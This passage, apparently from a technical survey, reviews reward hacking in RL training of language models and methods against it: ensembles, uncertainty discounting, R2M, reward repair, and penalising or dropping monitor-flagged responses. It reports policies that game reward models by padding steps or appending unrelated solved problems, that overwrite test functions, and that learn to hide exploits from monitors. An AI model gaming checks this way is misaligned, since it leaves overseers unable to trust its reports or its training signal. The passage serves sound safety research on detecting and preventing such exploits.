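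In one set of runs, the researchers placed no restrictions on the format of solutions. With the two reward models that judged individual solution steps, training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the verdict-only model, training progressed smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed, with accuracy on separate competition problems dropping to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem it was given and then add an unrelated problem it could already solve. The reward model judged the solution to the added problem instead and gave it full marks.

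The detailed judges were therefore no safer than the simple one, and the policy exploited them much sooner. The slower run is more worrying because its reward curve looked normal for hundreds of steps.

Training with these reward models could still improve a policy's mathematics. Once the researchers gave zero to solutions with more than one answer or with text after the answer, training with the reward model that explained its judgements raised the policy's average accuracy on three benchmarks from about 30% to 41%, compared with 38% for a programmed reward for the correct final answer. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough to improve a policy while having an error that the policy can exploit for full marks.

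Other rewards in the same project produced differently shaped curves. One weighted the verdict at 0.6 and the share of steps judged correct at 0.4. Its training reward rose steadily as the policy split simple operations into many small steps. For example, a solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If each version contained one wrong step, the longer one would earn only about 0.011 more. But when all the verdicts agree, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn even that small difference into a full-sized update. This formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers tested with this reward model.

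The researchers also tried a programmed reward for giving the most common answer among 16 attempts at the same problem. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with a reward for correct answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Once all 16 answers agree, the reward doesn't push the policy towards a different one.

As a control, Rahman and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip, and accuracy stayed at its starting level of 29.67%. Random rewards average about 0.5 throughout, so their curve is flat, but scores within a group still vary widely. A flat curve with wide variation within groups may therefore mean that the reward depends little on what the policy does.

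### A plateau without exploitation

In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to predict which position a particular Hacker News user would take in a discussion. They gave the policy the user's earlier comments and a list of possible positions. The programmed reward was based on whether the policy named the position the user had taken, with a penalty for badly formatted answers.

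Average accuracy on 283 validation examples rose from 21.4% to 25.0% by step 150, but only to 25.4% by step 300, a further gain of about one correct answer. All three runs improved overall, by 1.8, 3.9 and 6.4 percentage points.

The study reports no exploit, and the reward gave the policy few opportunities for one. Validation accuracy is close to a gold score here because the task itself is to predict the user's position. The reference labels will contain some errors, since another language model produced them from the user's comments. A policy could also gain accuracy by favouring popular positions without learning anything about the user. But the study did not show the over-optimisation pattern, in which gold reward falls behind a rising proxy.

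The plateau probably arose in part because the answers within a group often all earned the same reward. The share of groups with nonzero advantages fell from 44.0% in the first 50 steps to 40.3% in the last 50. In nearly all the other groups, the eight answers were all wrong or all correct. If the policy had had a 25% chance of success on every example, only about 10% of groups would have had such uniform results. The policy must instead have given nearly the same answer each time to many of the examples, so it rarely found a better one.

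This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because groups with a usable signal were only slightly less common at the end than at the start, when accuracy was still improving. Zhao and colleagues say only that the lack of contrast accompanied the plateau. The policy may have learned most of what it could from the users' histories, or the KL penalty may have held it back. A run with a smaller penalty would help separate these explanations.

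### What a rising validation reward adds

A rising validation reward is good evidence that the policy is not just memorising its training prompts, since what it learned carries over to new ones. But an exploit such as padding can carry over too, so the rise is not good evidence against exploitation.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an exploit that carried over to a different set of prompts. The policies trained on rewards from rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model typically uses to judge each answer. One policy trained on medical questions and was tested on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set. Its proxy and gold scores there rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. By the end, the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. A policy trained on science questions lost 22 points from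 its peak gold score within 600 steps.

The medical policy's reward on its training questions averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, so it had almost no room to rise, while its validation reward was still climbing. A developer could easily mistake this pattern for late but real progress on unfamiliar questions.

The table below gives the most likely reading of each combination of curves, assuming the gold reward is measured on held-out prompts and the changes are too large to be noise.

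| Training proxy | Validation proxy | Gold reward | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | Quality is improving, though some of the reward may already come from exploits |
| rises | rises | flat | Further proxy gains come from exploits, or exploits cancel real improvements |
| rises | rises | falls | Over-optimisation, with an exploit that carries over to new prompts |
| rises | flat or falls | flat or falls | Overfitting, or an exploit that works only on the training prompts |
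| rises | flat | rises | The proxy misses real improvements on new prompts, or the validation set is unrepresentative |
| flat | rises | falls | An exploit that already earns nearly full reward in training is still spreading to new prompts |
| flat | flat | flat | The policy has reached its ceiling, has no usable advantages or is held back by the KL penalty |
| flat | flat | falls | An exploit is replacing good responses that earn about the same reward |
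| falls | falls | falls | Unstable training, or the policy has collapsed onto poor responses |

Developers without a gold score cannot tell the first three rows apart, because all three have the same two proxy curves. They also cannot distinguish between the two rows in which both proxies are flat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats divergence between the proxy and the target as something to measure, because stronger optimisation does not always produce it.

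*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a proxy gain with no matching improvement in the task. In work by Wahi (2026), a prompt change raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model imitate the expected wording, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before. This example involved rewriting a prompt rather than training a policy, but a score that rewards familiar wording could cause the same problem in training.

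### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and must choose one to keep. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of choosing: keeping the final policy, keeping the one with the best recent training reward, or testing policies in separate validation episodes and keeping the best performer. They used PPO on seven simulated control tasks with programmed rewards, with 30 runs per task. To estimate how good each policy really was, they ran it from 500 starting positions.

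Validation found a better policy than each of the other two methods in about 66% of comparisons, and its advantage grew when performance had fallen further from its peak. The other methods are less reliable because the final policy may come just after a bad update, and an average over recent training episodes mixes the results of several policies. In the main comparison, validation used about 20% as many resources as training.

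But in these tasks, validation used the same programmed reward that defined success, so running more episodes gave a better estimate of the return the researchers wanted to maximize. With a flawed reward model, more validation prompts give a better estimate of the proxy reward, including reward earned through exploits. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward may therefore select the most exploitative one. In the three-behaviour example, it would select the last policy in the table, in which 92% of responses are exploits.

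In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation reward would select a policy from late in training, when the gold score was about 28%. The policy from around step 240 had a gold score of 31.2% but a lower validation reward. Stopping when validation reward stops improving has the same weakness, because it would let this run continue well past its best point.

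Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score is safer. But if people prefer one checkpoint's responses to another's 53% of the time, it takes about 1,100 independent comparisons for that lead to reach two standard errors. Developers can save money by collecting gold judgements for only a few widely spaced checkpoints, which they pick using the proxy curves and which include some from well before the proxy's peak.

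Choosing the highest gold score also favours lucky measurements. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest score will overstate that checkpoint's quality by about 3.7 points on average. Fresh judgements of the chosen checkpoint avoid this bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The last two could reveal problems that ordinary prompts miss.

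### A lag between training and validation reward

Ghosh and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking from training and validation rewards alone. In *Predictable GRPO*, they treat average reward like a weight on a spring that settles towards a resting point. Momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of each update into the next, gives the curve a slow start. They fit this formula to it:

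R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

Here R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau, and ω sets the speed. The reward rises fastest at t = 1/ω, when it has covered about 26% of the distance to the plateau. It has covered about 91% by t = 4/ω.

They tested the formula on the runs from their group-size comparison, which used a programmed reward for grade-school mathematics. The three models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and each was trained twice with groups of 4 responses and twice with groups of 16. The formula explained at least 91% of the variation in every average training curve.

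A good fit does not mean that the plateau will last. The formula can level off at only one value, so it cannot describe a curve that flattens and later climbs again. Fitted to the three-behaviour example up to t = 10, it would predict a final reward of about 0.7, but the exploit raises the proxy to 0.98 by t = 30.

To compare the two rewards, Ghosh and colleagues convert each into progress towards its own plateau:

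progress = (R − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

They then plot validation progress against training progress. If both advance at the same pace, the points fall on a diagonal line. If validation lags, the points fall below the line, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking. They also divide the speed at which validation reward approaches its plateau by the corresponding speed for training reward. They treat a ratio near 1 as healthy and a ratio near 0 as a sign of hacking.

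Ordinary overfitting can produce the same lag even when the policy hasn't exploited the reward. A policy may quickly memorise some training answers and take longer to learn methods that work on new problems. Suppose both rewards approach their plateaus exponentially, validation half as fast as training. When the training reward has made 86% of its progress, the validation reward has made only 63%, and the ratio is 0.5.

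If an exploit works as well on new prompts as on the training prompts, validation reward does not lag behind training reward. The points stay on the diagonal and the ratio stays near 1, even if gold reward is falling. The method can therefore detect only exploits that work less well on new prompts, and it cannot distinguish those from overfitting.

Measuring each reward's progress towards its own plateau can also hide a large gap between the two rewards. Suppose training reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while validation reward rises from 0.2 to only 0.4. If both complete the same fraction of their rise at each step, every point lies on the diagonal, although the final rewards differ by 0.5. Plotting the raw rewards would show the gap.

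Two of the three models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, showed the supposed sign of hacking with groups of four. But Ghosh and colleagues measured validation reward only every 100 steps, and their formula fitted it much worse in the runs with groups of four. They attribute the poor fits to the sparse measurements. Both the progress plot and the speed ratio use plateaus estimated from those fits. The ratio also becomes unreliable late in training, when the training curve has flattened and the calculation divides by a number near zero.

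The study had no separate gold score during training, but the researchers tested the final policies on eight other sets of mathematics problems. Average first-attempt accuracy rose on seven sets for the flagged DeepSeek runs and on five for the flagged Nemotron runs, and was unchanged on the rest. On GSM-Plus, which is close to the training problems, the flagged DeepSeek runs raised accuracy from 25.64% to 40.25%, while the same model with groups of 16 reached 30.83%. The two flagged policies had therefore become better at mathematics, so the method probably detected overfitting or noise in the sparse validation measurements.

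## What slows or stops exploitation during training

An exploit spreads when the learned reward is too high for it, the policy happens to sample it, and training then makes it more likely. Researchers have tried to intervene at each of these points. Some interventions remove the incentive, so that the exploit no longer earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Others leave the incentive in place but slow the policy's adoption of the exploit. Exploits can be rare at the end of a short run in either case, so a low exploit rate at the last step does not show whether the incentive is gone.

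### Averaging several reward models

Developers can reduce the error in a learned reward by training several reward models and averaging their scores, or by lowering the score where the models disagree. Coste and colleagues tested such ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Huang and colleagues group this work with other methods that penalise responses whose reward is uncertain.

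Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winner's true quality averaged 1.25 with one reward model. With five models whose errors are independent, averaging cuts the error variance to a fifth, and the winner's quality rises to about 1.6. If half of each model's error variance comes from an error shared by all five, quality reaches only 1.4, and adding more models with the same shared error would not raise it above about 1.44.

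Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models in an ensemble share errors. Models fitted to the same comparisons all learn any bias the raters share. If raters favor longer answers, for example, the models will agree on a high score for a padded answer, and their agreement will make that score look reliable.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, added a second measure of uncertainty, which is disagreement between the people who supply the reward. The method keeps five estimates of each action's value, meaning the total reward expected to follow it. It then picks the action with the highest

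score = value / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where the value is the average of the five estimates, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the annotators' rewards. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

Suppose λ is 2 and both weights are 0.5. An exploit with a value of 12, a σ_m of 1 and a σ_h of 3 scores 12/5, or 2.4. An honest action with a value of 6 and both deviations at 0.5 scores 6/2, or 3, so the agent chooses the honest action. If the annotators and the estimates all agreed on the exploit's value, it would score the full 12.

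The main experiments used small grid worlds with a programmed reward. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Trap squares earned 4 points under the proxy, but the true objective penalised them. On the smallest grid, Singha compared the full method with partial versions of it:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from the proxy | 16.2 |
| Five value estimates, no discount | 14.8 |
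| Five estimates and annotators, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement between estimates only | 4 |
| Discount for both | about 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the measurement changed which actions the agent preferred. On the largest grid, the full method cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm.

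However, the set-up favours the method. The annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic rewards on trap squares, so the annotators disagreed on those squares by design. The people who judged the robot hand would probably have agreed with one another, because they all saw the same misleading view.

Even when the agent avoided the traps, it did not do the task well. Its average true return on the smallest grid improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the averages in the same table, 9.1 observed and −4.0 true, differ by 13.1.

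The formula has a further weakness when values are negative, because dividing a loss makes it smaller. With a denominator of 5, an uncertain action worth −10 scores −2 and beats a certain action worth −3. An agent with only bad options could therefore favour the least understood one.

In a simulated walking task, ordinary algorithms reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent stayed near 110. Singha counts the lower return as a success because a separate policy, trained with a penalty for abrupt joint movements, averaged 108.3. But two policies with similar returns may walk quite differently, so this result is weaker evidence about exploitation than the trap visits are.

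### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, new comparisons during training prevented persistent exploitation, but people have to supply those comparisons. Huang and colleagues propose R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model), which updates the reward model without new labels.

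Under R2M, the reward model takes as input both the response and the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy's last layer produces for that response. A small added component combines the two before the final score. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to every prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It trains the added component and the scoring layer on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores within a group of responses. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which limits the extra computation.

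The table compares this with a frozen reward model and with a control that updates only the scoring layer, without the hidden states. All three trained runs used GRPO and a learned reward. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2. The summary results are for a smaller policy, with GPT-4 judging its summaries of Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Chat win rate, adjusted for length | Growth in chat answer length | Summary win rate |
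|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | – | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 29.5% | 17% | 75.2% |
| Scoring layer updated | 32.0% | 18% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 6% | 81.0% |

R2M produced the best policies and the least growth in answer length. The reduction was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, whose answers became 29% longer with R2M and 36% longer with the frozen model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% when it trained alongside Qwen and to 78.6% alongside Llama.

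This result is surprising because the reward model supplies its own training labels. If it overrates padding, it will tend to label padded responses as preferred, and training on those labels can strengthen the bias. Something like this may have happened in the control, which produced worse summaries than the frozen model did. The improvement seems to depend on the hidden states. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise in runs with another training algorithm, the adjusted chat win rate was 25.4% instead of 34.5%.

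The win rates describe finished policies. They show that R2M led to better responses after a fixed amount of training, but not whether quality had already peaked or would fall with further training.

### Repairing a faulty reward

Designers often have a programmed reward that is right about most behaviour and badly wrong about some. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep such a reward and learn a correction from preferences:

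repaired reward = programmed proxy + g

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. The preferences between them are used to refit g, and the next round begins.

Many different corrections would satisfy the same preferences, so the loss adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry term to keep the correction, g, small. The first applies to both behaviours in any pair that the original proxy already ranks correctly. The second applies to the preferred behaviour in any pair that the proxy ranks wrongly, so the fit tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour instead of raising the reward of the better one. Both terms weaken as the data grows, because the proxy's errors may not fit this pattern.

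A toy task about watering tomatoes shows why it matters which attempts are compared. The true reward is for the first visit to each tomato, but the proxy also rewards the agent for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes look watered. One alternative method learned a correction to the proxy only from comparisons between its own policy's attempts. All of these attempts headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward along that route, and the policy never explored the rest of the garden. A reference policy that waters a few other tomatoes gives the labeller a better attempt to prefer.

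Learning the whole reward from preferences failed differently. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave a high value to entering any square with a tomato, because runs that visited more such squares had always won their comparisons. The policy exploited this by staying on one tomato square indefinitely. The data had never separated watering a new tomato from returning to an old one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on this task and on simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. After the first round of preferences, no alternative significantly outperformed it on any task. On every task except traffic, it significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round. The preferences came from the true reward with some random noise, so the tests don't cover any bias that human judges might share.

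When policies trained on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. It eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, known as glucose monitoring, where the original proxy reward had put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

The repair rounds probably never included the behaviour that emerged in the longer run. Each insulin policy trained for 150 iterations in a round, so the comparisons could correct only behaviour learned in that time. The researchers prove that, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes noiseless preferences of a particular kind and a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. A policy still improving when the round ends is not yet optimal.

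### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

Developers can also leave the original reward in place and use a monitor to flag suspected exploits. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda) compares two ways of using the flags: subtracting a penalty from a flagged response's reward, and dropping the response from the update, which the paper calls screening.

Dropping a response and penalizing it should have different effects even if the monitor is perfect. Dropping a response amounts to giving it an advantage of zero, so under the growth equation the exploit's share doesn't change. A penalty large enough to make the advantage negative reduces that share.

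In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with GRPO for 200 steps. The programmed reward gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, but the policy could overwrite the test function with one it wrote itself. Before training, it exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. Without an intervention, exploits outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained policies exploited the loophole on 79% of test attempts.

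With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept exploitation at about 0% and dropping kept it at 0.9%. Under dropping, the policy also kept overwriting the test function in programs that were correct anyway. The monitor did not flag these programs, so training still reinforced most of the behavior an exploit needs. Both methods produced policies that programmed better than those trained without any loophole. The researchers had not expected this and do not know why.

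Real monitors make mistakes, and the size of the penalty then matters. Let a be the share of exploits that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, P the penalty, and q the policy's success rate on a problem. An exploit earns 3.5 − aP on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3q − fP. The exploit earns less only if

(a − f)P > 3(1 − q)

Wong and colleagues used a penalty of 3 and also simulated a monitor that is wrong at random 10% of the time, so a − f is 0.8. At these settings, the exploit still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. One of the three runs ended in heavy exploitation. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would probably have prevented it, but a larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest responses that the monitor flags by mistake.

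By the same arithmetic, when the monitor is wrong 30% of the time, the exploit has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem with a success rate below 60%. Yet none of those penalised runs ended above 20% exploitation. The incentive remained on most problems, so the policy may just not have found and reinforced the exploit within 200 steps. If so, the penalty delayed exploitation in these runs but did not remove the incentive for it.

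How well a monitor prevents exploitation depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as how many. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It was only about 80% accurate during training, but no run that penalised the responses it flagged learned the exploit. A language model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of exploits, and penalising the responses it flagged still gave some protection. When the researchers dropped flagged responses instead, one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge learned the exploit.

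Dropping flagged responses can fail when the monitor flags most of a batch. The few responses that remain are mostly failures with low rewards, so any exploit the monitor missed has a large influence on the update. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the responses, and exploits came to dominate the rest.

False alarms made the policy worse at solving problems. Less accurate monitors led to worse programming performance whether flagged programs were dropped or penalized. At the same monitor accuracy, dropping programs reduced test performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalizing them did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A penalty discourages everything in a wrongly flagged program, including the good parts, whereas dropping the program only means that the policy doesn't learn from it. Developers therefore face a trade-off between stronger protection and better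 performance on the task.

Most runs ended either with almost no exploitation or with 40 to 60%, so an average over three seeds can be a value that no run produced. Three clean runs are also weak evidence that a method prevents exploitation, because a method that fails a third of the time will still produce three clean runs about 30% of the time.

Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training against a monitor can also teach a policy to hide its exploitation. In the runs by Wong and colleagues where the policy learned the exploit despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. There were too few of these runs to establish why.

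The same project tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the policy during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, then removing that instruction after training. The hope is that the policy will exploit the tests only when it has the instruction. This worked well in some runs, but in others the policy kept almost all of the behaviour without the instruction.

### Delay or removal

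A KL penalty, an early-stopping rule and a different order of prompts all leave the proxy reward unchanged. An exploit that scores well at the start of training still scores well at the end, so these methods can only limit how far the policy goes in exploiting it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier.

The other interventions change how much reward the policy gets from an exploit, but only where they detect the error. For example, an ensemble of reward models can remove the incentive to exploit one model's quirk, but not a bias that all the models share.

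| Intervention | Cause addressed | Reward in the tests | Measured effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | errors peculiar to one reward model | learned | less over-optimisation | members share errors |
| Uncertainty discounting | high rewards with little agreement behind them | programmed, with simulated annotators | 93.6% fewer trap visits | true return stayed negative on the smallest grid |
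| R2M | reward model falls behind the policy | learned | accuracy up by 5 to 6 points, better responses | supplies its own labels, which can reinforce a bias |
| Preference-based repair | proxy overrates particular behaviours | programmed, with a learned correction | matched or beat the alternatives on four tasks | insulin policy deteriorated with longer training |
| Penalty for flagged responses | exploit has a positive advantage | programmed | exploitation about 0% instead of 79%, with a perfect monitor | missed exploits can still pay, and false alarms harm task performance |
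| Dropping flagged responses | training reinforces the exploit | programmed | exploitation 0.9% instead of 79%, with a perfect monitor | a few missed exploits can dominate a reduced batch |
| KL penalty or early stopping | policy moves too far | learned and programmed | less over-optimisation | exploit still pays, and real improvement also slows |

Running training well past its planned end is a practical way to check whether an exploit has been removed or only delayed, and it revealed the weakness in the insulin reward. A correction also has to stay in place, because a policy can resume an old exploit much faster than it first learned it. This happened when Beigi and colleagues returned a policy to its flawed reward.
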